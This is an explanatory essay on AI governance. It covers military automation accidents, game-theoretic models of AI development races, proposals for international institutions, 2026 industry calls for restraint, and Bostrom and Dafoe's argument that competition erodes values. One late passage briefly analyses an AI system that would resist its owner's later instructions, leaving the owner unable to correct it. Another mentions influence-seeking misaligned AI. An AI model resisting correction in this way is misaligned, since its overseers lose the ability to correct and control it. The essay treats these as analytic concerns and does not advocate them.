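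Such failures have already killed people. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, a Patriot missile battery misidentified a British jet as hostile. The operator did not override the system in time, and its missile killed both crew members. The US Army then took the batteries off automatic mode, but one unit misunderstood an order and switched automatic mode back on, and another missile killed a US Navy pilot. Neither accident led to a war, but they show that a human veto provides little protection when the operator has only seconds to decide and no other source of information.

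Danzig used the same historical example as Zwetsloot and Dafoe. As Breaking Defense reported it, the German emperor asked in 1914 whether he could fight Russia without also fighting France. His generals said no, because changing the mobilization plan would throw the army into chaos. The emperor had the final say, but the plan had left him with no good alternative. AI might have helped by working out a new plan in time, but it might also produce plans too complicated for anyone giving the order to understand.

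### What governments have said about human control

Governments have mostly responded to such worries by promising that people will make the final decision. A 2012 Pentagon directive, revised in 2023, requires that autonomous weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define what level is appropriate or require a person to approve each attack.

At United Nations talks in April 2018, China supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. Its position paper defined these weapons very narrowly: among other conditions, they had to operate without human control throughout their task and be impossible to stop once started. Few armed forces would want such a weapon, so the ban would have little effect on the weapons they are likely to build. The disarmament agenda of the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, was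 broader. According to a United Nations publication on military AI, it stressed the need to keep human control over weapons systems in general.

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was an easy promise to make. Geist and Lohn observed that neither American nor Soviet leaders wanted to hand that decision to computers during the Cold War, partly because they were determined to keep it for themselves. The Soviet Union reportedly considered a system nicknamed "Dead Hand" that would launch missiles automatically if it lost contact with the country's leaders. It instead chose a version that passed the authority to officers in the field.

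A promise to keep the launch decision under human control also leaves out the information and advice behind that decision. A president could have full control over whether to fire the country's missiles, even after advice from an AI system had convinced them that the missiles would not survive the night. Geist and Lohn thought that once an AI system had played parts of military wargames at a superhuman level, commanders would probably trust it at least as much as they trusted their human advisers. Some workshop participants were sure that leaders would never let a computer influence a decision about nuclear war, while others could easily imagine it, and the split seemed to be generational. If leaders do rely on such a system, the danger is that they trust it too much or that an enemy learns how to deceive it.

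## Races that trade safety for speed

Companies that build AI, like armies that use it, can lose to a faster rival. The 2018 agenda treated this pressure as a major reason developers might build dangerous systems they would rather not build. Oxford researchers had modeled the problem five years earlier. By 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies were describing their own situation in similar terms.

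### Two conditions for a dangerous race

Dafoe defines a technology race as a contest in which being ahead of others brings large gains. Competitors therefore have a strong reason to give up other things for a better chance of winning. How much safety they give up depends on the *safety-performance trade-off*, the amount of speed or capability a developer must sacrifice to make a system safer.

Suppose that coming first is worth $10 billion to a company and coming second is worth $8 billion. Three months of extra testing would lower its chance of coming first from 60% to 40%, which costs it $0.4 billion on average. If second place is worth nothing, the same testing costs $2 billion. But if three days of testing are enough and barely change the company's chances, the testing costs little in both cases. The danger is greatest when first place is worth much more than second and safety takes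 a long time.

Dafoe wanted researchers to estimate a "safety production function", meaning how much safety a developer gets from inputs such as money, computing power, skilled staff, testing time and limits on what the system can do. He wrote that optimists thought developers could reliably prevent catastrophes for 1–10% of the cost of building the system, while others put the figure at 10–100% and pessimists at more than 100%.

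People who held the middle view still disagreed about whether developers would do what safety required. Some thought companies already had good reason to, as bridge builders do. Others expected a few accidents to bring lawsuits and regulation, or thought humanity would muddle through as it had with nuclear weapons. The most pessimistic expected overconfidence and the pursuit of profit and power to lead developers to neglect safety. Dafoe thought this last view was most likely to be right if reckless development produced no recoverable accidents to serve as warnings, and if most of the safety came from a long period of testing near the end, which a developer in a close race would skip.

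Dafoe was less sure how the size of the lead affects the danger. Close races are plausibly more dangerous, because a developer with a big lead can slow down and still stay ahead. If so, leading developers should arguably stop their methods from spreading, which conflicts with the open culture of AI research. But he also cited a model by the economist Johannes Hörner in which competitors race hardest when they are far apart.

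### A model of the race

The agenda's main source on this question was *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short paper from the Future of Humanity Institute that models n teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

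A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If another team's AI works, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is *enmity*. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and let the stronger one be ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a level just below s − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win instead, it can expect s(1 − e). Overtaking is therefore not worthwhile as long as

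s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader chooses the highest safety level that won't lose it the race, which is s = Δ/e (its lead divided by enmity), or complete safety if Δ/e is more than 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, it chooses 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. The second team could win by cutting its own safety to 0.2, but it would gain nothing by doing so, because winning that way and letting the leader win (0.4 × 0.5) are both worth 0.2 to it. If the leader raised its safety to 0.5, the second team could win with safety of 0.3, which would be worth 0.3 to it, more than the 0.25 it would get by letting the leader win.

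Neither team benefits from the 60% risk, since the stronger team wins either way. With complete safety, the leader's payoff would rise from 0.4 to 1 and the second team's from 0.2 to 0.5. But the second team can't credibly promise to hold back, because if the leader chose complete safety, the second team would do better by cutting its own safety and winning. The same commitment problem can lead a declining state to start a war. Complete safety would be possible without a promise only if the lead grew to 0.5 or enmity fell to 0.2.

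Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk at three levels of information when capabilities are random. The table shows the values their formulas give for μ = 2.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
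| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity and fewer teams make the race safer, but information about capabilities, surprisingly, makes it more dangerous. Teams without that information can't tell whether cutting corners would change who wins. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that knows its rival is close has to match the risks the rival is willing to take.

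When capability matters little and enmity is low, however, it can be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own. With two teams and both μ and e at 0.5, the risk is 67% if they know each other's capabilities and 78% if they know only their own. More teams can also help if each knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to about 1.3% with five, because the best of five teams is less likely to be a weak one that took risks with safety.

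The model assumes that each unit of safety reduces speed by exactly one unit, that the race has a definite end, and that only the winner's AI can cause harm. A commenter on *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, suggested that teams would need some minimum level of safety just to build something that works. The model is too simple for its percentages to be forecasts, but the reasoning behind Δ/e applies whenever a rival could win by being more reckless.

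The result about information is harder to apply. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams might sometimes do better to keep their knowledge private, but acknowledged that secrecy can interfere with building trust. Their model is about knowledge of capability, but two companies that agree to test their systems for six months also need to know whether the other is doing the tests. That knowledge makes the agreement easier to keep. An outside inspector could in principle confirm the tests without revealing how strong each company's system is, though in practice a thorough safety test will often reveal the system's strength too.

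### How much risk rivals might accept

In 2022 Dafoe roughly estimated the danger of a race between two governments by comparing it to an *all-pay auction*, in which everyone pays their bid but only the highest bidder gets the prize. The governments bid with risk, each raising the danger until one backs down. Under typical assumptions, each player in a two-player all-pay auction pays, on average, a third of the prize's average value. Dafoe concluded that if a leader thinks winning would improve on the present by as much as a nuclear war would worsen it, that leader should be willing to race up to a 33% chance of nuclear war.

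This fraction arises in a standard case where each player knows what the prize is worth to itself, but only the range of what it might be worth to the other. If both values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, a player who values the prize at v does best by bidding v²/2. The average bid is then 1/6, a third of the average value of 1/2. Players who care little about the prize bid very little, which keeps the average down.

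The answer changes if both players know that the prize is worth exactly V to each of them. Both must then bid at random, because a rival who could predict a player's bid would go slightly higher. Let F(b) be the chance that the rival bids less than b. A bid of b brings an average gain of F(b)V − b, while staying out brings nothing. A player will choose at random among many bids only if all of them are equally good, so F(b) must equal b/V. Bids are therefore spread evenly between 0 and V and average V/2. Each player now bids an average of half the prize's value instead of a third, so together they use up all of it on average.

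An auction model treats a risk of war like money already spent, although a war would also destroy the prize. Suppose instead that the danger continues minute by minute until one side gives in or war breaks out, and that each side would gain as much from winning as it would lose from war. Each side will carry on only if its rival is at least as likely to give in during the next minute as war is to start. If those chances are equal for both sides, the contest is equally likely to end with the first side giving in, the second giving in, or war. The chance of war is therefore again one third, even though the stakes are known. If each side would gain twice as much from winning as it would lose from war, the chance of war would be one half.

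Dafoe's figure is reasonable for leaders who value winning that highly, but there may be few such leaders. He was more worried that real leaders would behave worse than the model's players, who are rational and understand the game. He mentioned an economists' joke that the quickest way to raise $100 is to hold an all-pay auction for $10, since some bidders won't see the trap until they have paid too much. Leaders may also be overconfident, or feel that their honor or their regime's survival depends on not backing down.

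Disagreement about how to make AI safe can be another problem. Each developer may sincerely think its own methods are safer than its rivals', conclude that the others are being reckless, and take more risks to stay ahead of them. The developers most optimistic about their own methods would then tend to race hardest. The 2013 and 2022 models leave this out, because every player in them knows how much risk it is taking.

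### Customers who want safety

A reader of Dafoe's 2020 essay objected that competition often makes products safer, because many customers will pay more for a safe car or baby seat and manufacturers advertise safety to attract them. The reader agreed that competition would probably make AI less safe, but thought this was because an unsafe system can harm people who neither built nor bought it. In the reader's view, advanced AI would not be a big problem if it could kill only its developers and their customers.

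Dafoe replied that he had meant safety for the developer, and perhaps for the world, rather than for the buyer. A self-driving car that keeps crashing won't sell, so its maker will fix that fault to compete. He suggested using "safety" only for precautions that don't help a developer win. By this definition, competition can't reward safety directly, so the useful question is how much of the danger customers would notice and care about.

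He also disagreed that harm to outsiders was necessary. A person may sensibly accept more danger to themselves to keep up in a tougher contest, as bidders in an all-pay auction do. He described competitive pressure as the slope of the curve relating a player's effort to its chance of winning. The curve is flat if luck decides the outcome or one player is far ahead, and it can be very steep when two players are level. Each player's effort also lowers the other's chance, so together they put too much into winning even if nobody else is affected.

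Another reader pointed out that carmakers took decades to fit seat belts as standard. The first reader replied by citing a source that only 2% of Ford buyers had chosen them as a $27 option. If that is right, carmakers were responding to customers who wanted too little safety. Both readers' examples concern dangers that a buyer can see, so the objection is much weaker for a system whose worst failures are rare and hard to foresee, and mostly harm people other than the buyer.

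### When companies can cooperate

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, described the same problem for companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They noted that drug companies also gain from being first, but don't usually race to the bottom on safety. They thought the most likely reason was that regulators, courts and customers make an unsafe drug expensive for the company that sells it.

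They expected these pressures to be weaker for AI. Customers can't easily judge whether a complex model is safe, and often neither can regulators or the developer. The victims may be people who never used the system. The damages from a very large disaster could exceed what a company can pay, so the threat of a lawsuit would not make it careful enough. Companies can also move to a country with looser rules.

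To find out what makes cooperation easier, Askell and colleagues used a game in which two companies each decide whether to develop AI responsibly. A company gets a if both do, b if it alone does, c if only its rival does, and d if neither does. If it thinks its rival will be responsible with probability p, it should be responsible too when

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d.

Each of the five terms gives a way to encourage cooperation:

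- **High trust** (a higher p): each company is more confident that the other will cooperate.
- **Shared upside** (a higher a): both gain more if both are careful.
- **Low exposure** (a higher b): a careful company loses less if its rival is careless.
- **Low advantage** (a lower c): a careless company gains less from its rival's restraint.
- **Shared downside** (a lower d): both do worse if both are careless.

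Suppose a company's payoff is a = 3 if both it and its rival are careful, b = 0 if only the rival is careless, c = 4 if only the company is careless, and d = 1 if both are careless. The company does better by being careless whatever its rival does, so no amount of trust is enough to make cooperation worthwhile. If a fine for exploiting a careful rival cuts c to 2, the company should cooperate when it is more than 50% confident that its rival will too. With the fine in place, raising a to 4, raising b to 0.5, or cutting d to 0.5 would each lower this threshold to one third. Trust and incentives also reinforce each other, because a company that sees its rival's incentives improve has better reason to trust it.

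The same company can therefore behave differently without becoming more or less ethical. To examine a bad case, Askell and colleagues assumed that companies care only about profit, though they did not believe this. They warned that the assumption could be self-fulfilling if companies came to expect one another to act that way.

"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" (2019) proposed four strategies: correcting mistaken beliefs about AI development, working together on shared research problems, opening development to more oversight, and rewarding companies that keep to high standards. One such mistaken belief was that the companies' interests conflict more than they do. Experience in other industries suggested that promises work best with some enforcement. American nuclear operators run an inspection body that experts generally consider more successful than the chemical industry's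 voluntary program, possibly because a government regulator can punish operators who fall short.

In 2018, OpenAI had already made an unusual promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building artificial general intelligence first. In the 2013 model, keeping this promise would remove a team and greatly reduce enmity. But OpenAI would decide which projects share its values, and it may find it hardest to judge a rival generously when that rival is about to win.

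Askell and colleagues qualified their argument. Being first may bring little advantage, since companies that enter a market later can learn from the leader's mistakes and often overtake it. The race might also have no finish, in which case companies could punish one another for breaking agreements, making cooperation easier than if they interacted only once. Cooperation would be hardest if one sudden advance put a company years ahead, because it would then have little to fear from the others' retaliation.

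### Agreements between governments

Companies can ask a government to impose rules on all of them, but governments have no such authority above them. The 2018 agenda therefore considered arrangements that governments could make themselves. The loosest is a norm, a shared understanding of what is unacceptable, which can arise without negotiation but tends to be crude. Treaties are more precise, and institutions can also settle unclear cases and check whether members comply. Dafoe suggested six conditions that make such cooperation more likely.

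| Condition | His view of AI in 2018 |
|---|---|
| Both sides see much to gain from an agreement and little from acting alone | Could be favorable, if both come to fear an unrestrained race |
| They otherwise trust each other | Fairly favorable, since relations between China and the West were better than in other arms races |
| They agree on what counts as compliance | Unfavorable |
| Each can verify compliance easily, publicly and quickly | Unfavorable, though technical research might help |
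| A side that complies risks little if the other cheats | Unfavorable, though technical research might help |
| Neither side gains much by cheating | Unfavorable |

The risk from cheating depends partly on "breakout time", or how long a cheater would need to gain a decisive advantage. If this takes five years, the other side can notice and respond, but if it takes a few weeks of computing, even good inspections may come too late.

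By 2022 Dafoe was less hopeful about relations between the great powers. China had effectively banned most Western AI services, and the United States was trying to make its own chip supply independent while keeping China's dependent. Drawing on work with Zaidi, he also said AI would probably be harder to control than nuclear weapons because it has much more civilian value, its dangers are harder to see, and the people who can build it are more widely spread. Nuclear weapons also eventually stop being worth improving, because a country that can already retaliate gains little from its 300th warhead. If better AI always brings more power, countries may always have a reason to race.

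An inspection has to reveal enough about a country's AI systems to reassure its rival, but some of what it reveals could help the rival attack the country or catch up. This is a practical form of the information problem in the 2013 model, and an independent inspector could again reduce it.

The agenda described four models for an international institution, each stronger than the one before. The first would only set safety standards, so that everyone knew what compliance meant. Dafoe considered this "almost certainly worth pursuing and feasible". The second, like the World Trade Organization or the International Atomic Energy Agency, would also check for violations and authorize its members to impose sanctions. The third would have enough power to enforce the rules itself. The fourth would control the dangerous technology directly and have a monopoly on developing it. Its name, the "Atomic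 Development Authority", comes from the failed American plans of 1946 to put nuclear technology under international control.

A standards agency can't stop a determined cheater. Under the second model, a great power can be sanctioned only if other great powers are willing to do it. An agency with a monopoly would end the race between countries, but countries would have to hand over what they may regard as the world's most important military technology. Dafoe asked what might persuade them to do so but did not have an answer.

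He also worried about what such an agency could become. Preventing new extreme risks might require central control of AI development, or extensive surveillance of every project and the power to shut any of them down. Whoever ran this system would have great power over everyone else. The agenda named two opposite dangers: totalitarian capture, in which a small group takes over the institution, and tyranny of the majority. It listed the protections that countries have used against them, such as free elections, independent courts, divided powers and constitutional rights.

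Those protections have worked in countries where rulers also needed the support of many people, and AI could make that support less necessary. An agency with the world's best AI, few employees and no outside rival might be very hard to remove if it abused its position. Dafoe therefore asked for the "least infringing" arrangement that would keep the world safe, and thought cooperation among several powers might be enough. He described security and autonomy as two principles in tension and did not rank them. Leaving them unranked is sensible while nobody knows how dangerous the race is, because few people would accept a world monopoly to prevent a 1% chance of catastrophe from racing, but many might if the chance were 60%.

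### Racing and restraint in 2026

Anthropic, a leading AI developer, is the clearest recent test of whether a company will hold back when its competitors do not. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the company's safety policy, from 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not have adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The third version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment.

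Anthropic's explanation follows the logic of a race to the bottom. If one developer paused while others went ahead, the company wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Careful developers would also lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

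This argument may be correct, but it is also convenient for a company that wants to keep going. Any developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals can make the same argument, and Dafoe had warned that most would see themselves that way. If they all act on it, none of them will pause. Anthropic's change is strong evidence that developers feel the pressure the agenda described, but weaker evidence that a pause would have failed, because the company never found out how its rivals would respond to one.

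In September 2026 the same companies began calling for restraint together. After an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the threat AI posed to humanity, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on September 12 arguing that developers needed to pace their work. Within nine hours, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all endorsed the essay or its general direction, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown.

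Such statements can help because a company is more willing to slow down if it knows its rivals also want to. They are also easy to make. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise the proposal was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from competitors. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) listed other obstacles, including the profit motive, President Trump's opposition and the White House's wish to stay ahead of China. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public, though Altman said OpenAI would not do so that year because it had too much safety work.

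Amodei acknowledged a limit that closely resembles the result of the 2013 model, in which the size of a leader's lead limits how careful it can be. He wrote that how far democracies could slow down would be "limited by the lead that U.S. companies have over authoritarian regimes". If they slowed by more than that, Chinese projects would overtake them. Even if American companies cooperated perfectly, they would therefore have limited time for testing, unless they extended their lead or the two countries became less afraid of each other's success. In terms of the model's ratio Δ/e, Amodei addresses only the lead (Δ) and takes the enmity (e) as given.

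Anthropic later partly met Sacks's challenge. On November 30 it said it had delayed its next system's *pre-training*, the first and largest stage of building a model, until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). This counts against the strongest version of the race argument, in which no developer ever slows down alone. But a leader with some room to spare would also accept a short delay in the race model, so a delay long enough to let a rival pass would be a better test.

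According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), a summary of reporting by Axios, Amodei also proposed rules for every company, including mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a new model to help build the next one. He suggested letting the government block a training run or a release. OpenAI's leaders proposed requiring developers to show that their safety measures work before building smarter systems. Sacks repeated his charge of regulatory capture.

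He may be right that large companies can bear the cost of audits more easily than small ones. That is a reason to exempt developers far from the frontier, but it doesn't show that the leading companies would be equally careful without the rules. A pause that binds all of them would address Anthropic's complaint from February, because a company that stopped to test would no longer fall behind its American rivals, though a rival in China would still gain up to three months with each pause.

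An American law can't solve that part of the problem. In September 2026, Axios reported in "U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions" that the American and Chinese governments had agreed to hold talks on AI, and the United States announced a channel for handling AI incidents. Talks could help with the first of Dafoe's six conditions by showing each government that the other also fears an unrestrained race. A channel for incidents could stop one side from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. But neither amounts to the weakest of his four institutions, an agency that sets common safety standards. A government that wanted to slow down would still need a way to check that its rival was doing the same.

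## Value erosion when every system obeys its owner

A developer in a close race gives up safety because safety slows it down. Competitors may give up other things they care about for the same reason. Dafoe called this "systematic value erosion from competition" and listed it last among the four catastrophic risks in his 2018 agenda. He wrote that it could happen "even if we escape the previous three acute risks", which were totalitarianism, great-power war and superhuman AI not fully aligned with human values.

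In this scenario, no tyrant rules, the great powers are at peace, and AI systems do what their owners want. The systems may obey because engineers have solved the alignment problem, or because nobody has built one powerful enough to escape control. Either way, any remaining harm has to come from the owners and the rivalry between them.

In the mechanism Dafoe described, each actor repeatedly faces a "steep trade-off" between pursuing its final values and adapting to the competition to gain power and wealth. A *final value* is something an actor wants for its own sake, while power and wealth are *instrumental*, meaning useful for getting other things.

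Suppose the owner of a chain of nursing homes wants staff to spend an hour a day talking with each resident. A rival chain hands most of its care to machines, which do the work safely, and cuts its prices by a third. The owner can halve the conversations or lose residents. The next year the rival cuts prices again. After ten years the conversations have stopped, or the owner has sold the business to someone who doesn't hold them. Every machine followed its owner's instructions, and no single cut looked like a disaster. If the conversations had cost very little, or families had been willing to pay for them, the trade-off would not have been steep and the owner could have kept them.

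### From copied minds to anything of value

Dafoe's main source for the idea was *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), a paper by his Oxford colleague Nick Bostrom. Bostrom attacked what he called the Panglossian view, that evolution has produced better and better forms of life and will continue to do so. He argued that past progress is poor evidence about the future, and described two ways competition could lead to a world that is technologically advanced but nearly worthless, though he did not predict that this would happen.

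Both scenarios start with *uploads*, which are human minds running on computers. In the first, uploads find that they can rent mental skills more cheaply than they can maintain their own. An upload rents a module for arithmetic, then one to put its thoughts into words, and finally an executive module to run its life. Uploads that keep doing these things themselves gradually lose out to more efficient rivals. The most efficient combinations of modules might not resemble a human mind at all, and might not be conscious, so such a society could have enormous wealth with nobody to enjoy it.

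In the second scenario the workers remain conscious but have no time for love, jokes, games or music. They do repetitive work aimed at "improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

Bostrom thought today's comfortable lives were a weak argument against these scenarios. Average income can rise only while the economy grows faster than the population, and human populations grow slowly because children take years to mature and many people don't want large families. Uploads could copy themselves in moments. If the economy doubled in a year while the number of uploads doubled every month, average income would fall to about 1/2,000 of its starting level. In practice the copying would stop once uploads earned barely enough to keep running. An upload that spent anything on enjoyment would then have less to spend on making copies.

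One hope is that art and wit would survive as ways to show off ability. A peacock's tail is a burden to grow and carry, so it proves that its owner is healthy, and people may tell jokes partly to show that they are clever. Bostrom gave several reasons to doubt this. Uploads don't need to attract mates, and an auditor could inspect a mind directly instead of relying on such signals. A wasteful display may also have no value in itself, as when Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by publicly destroying their own wealth.

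Bostrom returned to the subject in the chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014) on multipolar outcomes. Assadi's GovAI paper, *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, cites that chapter for the suggestion that digital minds could lose features that no longer help them compete, as whales lost their feet, and that consciousness might be one of those features. The economist Robin Hanson described a related world in much more detail in *The Age of Em* (2016), where emulations of human brains do almost all the work and earn about enough to survive. Dafoe read the book as describing a world that loses most of the value that doesn't help anyone compete, although Hanson put little emphasis on the loss. According to Assadi, writers still disagree about how good life in such a world would be.

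In a 2020 essay, Dafoe made the argument without uploads. He started from the trade-off between safety and performance and observed that competition can likewise erode any human value that gets in the way of winning. He developed this in 2022 in the opening chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, edited by Bullock, Chen and colleagues, naming sustainability, privacy, equality and decentralized technological development as values that global economic competition may already be eroding. In the long run, he wrote, the winners could be types of organization, countries or autonomous AI systems that lock in undesirable values.

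His most specific evidence was the talking points Mark Zuckerberg had prepared for a congressional hearing. If anyone proposed breaking up Facebook, Zuckerberg planned to reply that this would weaken a "key asset for America" and strengthen Chinese companies. The talking points show that Facebook expected the argument about Chinese competition to persuade legislators, though not that a breakup would have helped China.

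Privacy is a harder case. A reader of the 2020 essay objected that governments, which face little direct competition, had done much of the damage to privacy, and that consumers had given up the rest in return for cheaper services. Competition eroded a value in that exchange only if most consumers would have preferred a rule that protected everyone's privacy, even at a higher price. Otherwise, it gave them what they wanted. In other cases, erosion can be separated from ordinary change by asking whether the competitors themselves would have accepted a binding limit on all of them.

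Dafoe also cited the "greedy patterns" that the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described in 2019. These are only loosely related to value erosion, because Christiano was worried about influence-seeking patterns that emerge in AI systems without anyone intending them. That is a misalignment problem, but value erosion can occur without misalignment.

### What a tenth of the return costs

Suppose two owners each have $1 million invested in AI businesses that return 20% a year. The first spends a tenth of each year's return on something it values and reinvests the rest, so its wealth grows by 18% a year. The second reinvests everything and grows by 20%. After *t* years, the first has

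(1.18 / 1.20)^t

times as much as the second. This is about 0.43 after 50 years, which gives the first owner 30% of their combined wealth. After 200 years it has 3%.

The speed of the decline depends on the gap between the two growth rates. The table shows the first owner's share of the combined wealth under three assumptions.

| Years | Spends a tenth of a 20% return | Spends a tenth of a 5% return | Spends a hundredth of a 20% return |
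|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30% | 44% | 48% |
| 100 | 16% | 38% | 46% |
| 200 | 3% | 28% | 42% |

An owner who spends a tenth of its return therefore loses its share of wealth much faster in a fast-growing economy. If AI raised returns from 5% to 20% and the owner kept spending a tenth of them, it would lose more of its share in 50 years than it would have lost in a century at 5%.

The first owner never becomes poor, and after 50 years its $1 million has grown to $3.9 billion. Bostrom distinguished two ways one group can outcompete another. It can take the other's resources until none are left, or it can merely grow faster until the other controls a tiny fraction of the total. He considered the second outcome a disaster too, because the faster group uses resources that could have supported worthwhile lives. People who think a small but rich community is good enough will find that outcome much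 less alarming.

A small share of wealth is also dangerous because the richer owner can outbid the other for land, lobbyists and eventually weapons. Bostrom expected some groups to foresee this and abandon their values before anyone overtook them, possibly long before.

A few single-minded competitors are enough to start the process. If 100 owners start with equal shares, and 99 of them spend a tenth of their return while one spends nothing, that one owner has 23% of the total after 200 years and 89% after 400.

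### Compete now, spend later

The first owner could avoid all of this by waiting. If it reinvests everything for 50 years, it keeps its half share and has $9.1 billion. If it instead spent a tenth of its return each year, it would have $3.9 billion and would have spent about $440 million. After waiting, the owner could spend the same $440 million in a single day and still have more than twice as much left as if it had spent along the way.

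The main objection to value erosion is that competition doesn't have to favor people who want growth for its own sake. Whatever someone wants for the distant future, they have the same reasons as anyone else to survive, grow and defend themselves in the meantime. Assadi credits this objection to Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the 2013 race model, and says that Christiano later elaborated it.

Shulman gave the example of two civilizations spreading through space, one that wants to create happy lives and one that wants only to expand. Their probes have to carry a huge amount of technical information anyway, so an extra instruction to create happy lives once there is nowhere left to go would add almost nothing to the load. Shulman suggested it might slow the probes by one part in a trillion, or a hundredth of a light-year over a journey of 10 billion light-years.

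Christiano expected selection to favor patience, so that influence would gradually pass to the people who care most about the distant future, and he thought their values would be fairly altruistic. But he accepted that narrowly personal wishes would die out along the way. Much of what people value today is personal in this way. A nurse who wants interesting work and time with her children would not benefit from money that someone spends on happiness 200 years from now.

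The plan also requires the competition to end. If the patient owner starts spending a tenth of its return in year 50 while its rival continues to reinvest, its share falls from 50% to 30% by year 100, the same drop it would have seen over the first 50 years had it started spending then. If it keeps waiting for a safer moment, it may never start spending, and would then behave exactly like the rival whose values it rejects.

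Shulman's answer was that the race for space must eventually end, because the universe is expanding and only a limited number of galaxies are within reach. Growth on Earth has limits too. At 20% a year, $1 million would become about $7 sextillion in 200 years, so growth would have to slow long before then. But when owners can no longer grow, they can still try to take what others have. Assadi therefore argued that the objection holds only if defense has a strong and lasting advantage, so that a group could stop competing without losing what it holds. The expansion of the universe might eventually provide this advantage, since it will cut groups of galaxies off from one another, but that will take tens of billions of years. Assadi also thought that people might have to give up consumption now for benefits far in the future, and was unsure that they would.

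### When waiting fails

Some values need continuous spending. A community that wants its language to survive needs children to learn it in every generation, so it can't stop for 50 years and start again. The same is true of an old forest or a working democracy. The outcome depends on how little the owner can spend to keep such a thing alive. If the owner can reduce its spending to a hundredth of its return, it still has 42% of the total after 200 years, and can restore the rest when the competition ends. If it must spend at least a tenth, it has the same 3% as before.

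Delay can also change what an actor values. A charity that decides to grow for 50 years before helping anyone will promote people who are good at growth, and by the end its directors may want nothing else. If its original purpose has a 5% chance of disappearing in each decade, it has only a 36% chance of lasting 200 years. Bostrom pointed out that to offset such losses, at least as many people who care only about growth would have to start caring about something more.

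Assadi suggested that a system with general human-level abilities could preserve detailed information about a group's values for as long as the group wanted. The system would not age, it could correct copying errors, and its owners could restore an earlier version if its goals drifted.

Obedience alone would not protect a system's original purpose. A system that does whatever its owner currently wants will follow the owner's new wishes, including any shaped by decades of competition. To guard the original purpose, it would have to resist the owner's later instructions, and the owner could then no longer fully correct it. Bostrom saw a related problem with trying to stop every unwanted change among people. Doing so might require a completely static society, with no experiments or reorganization, which he considered undesirable in itself.

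The objection is weakest when human involvement is itself the competitive disadvantage. Suppose the first owner wants people to make the important decisions in its business because it values people running their own affairs. Those people take a week over a decision that the rival's system makes in a minute. The owner could hand over the decisions for 50 years, planning to take them back, but during that time it would lose what it wanted to protect. By the end it might have nobody who understood the business well enough to take over. Bostrom's uploads were in the same position when they hired executive modules to make their choices.

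Bostrom considered a version of the objection in 2004, eight years before Shulman. He asked why people in a free market would not sensibly divide their money between investing and enjoying life, and gave three reasons for doubt. One was that values might change. Another was that property rights may fail, because a more productive group could rob the others or persuade governments to pass laws in its favor. Robbery mostly threatens owners who are already spending, because a patient owner is as rich as its rival and can defend itself just as well, at least until it stops competing.

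His remaining reason applies even to patient owners. Suppose a million of them want worthwhile lives to continue in the distant future, and each would gladly give $1,000 if all the others did the same. Each knows that its own $1,000 would be a millionth of the fund and make almost no difference, so they all spend the money on something else and the fund gets nothing. Patient owners could win half of the world's wealth and still have this problem if that half were split among a million of them.

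The objection therefore works well for a single, stable owner with a goal it can write down now and achieve later, such as filling distant galaxies with happy people. It works much less well for the values Dafoe lists, such as privacy and equality. People can't save these up to enjoy after the competition ends, and they may stop asking for them if they go without them for long enough.

### Farming and the last two centuries

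Another common objection is that technology and competition have long advanced together, and people now live longer and more freely than ever. Dafoe noted that its proponents usually also think that important individuals, such as the founders of the United States, steer history by their choices. He replied that life did not obviously improve after earlier technological revolutions, including farming, and that the more recent gains may last only as long as human labor remains highly valuable.

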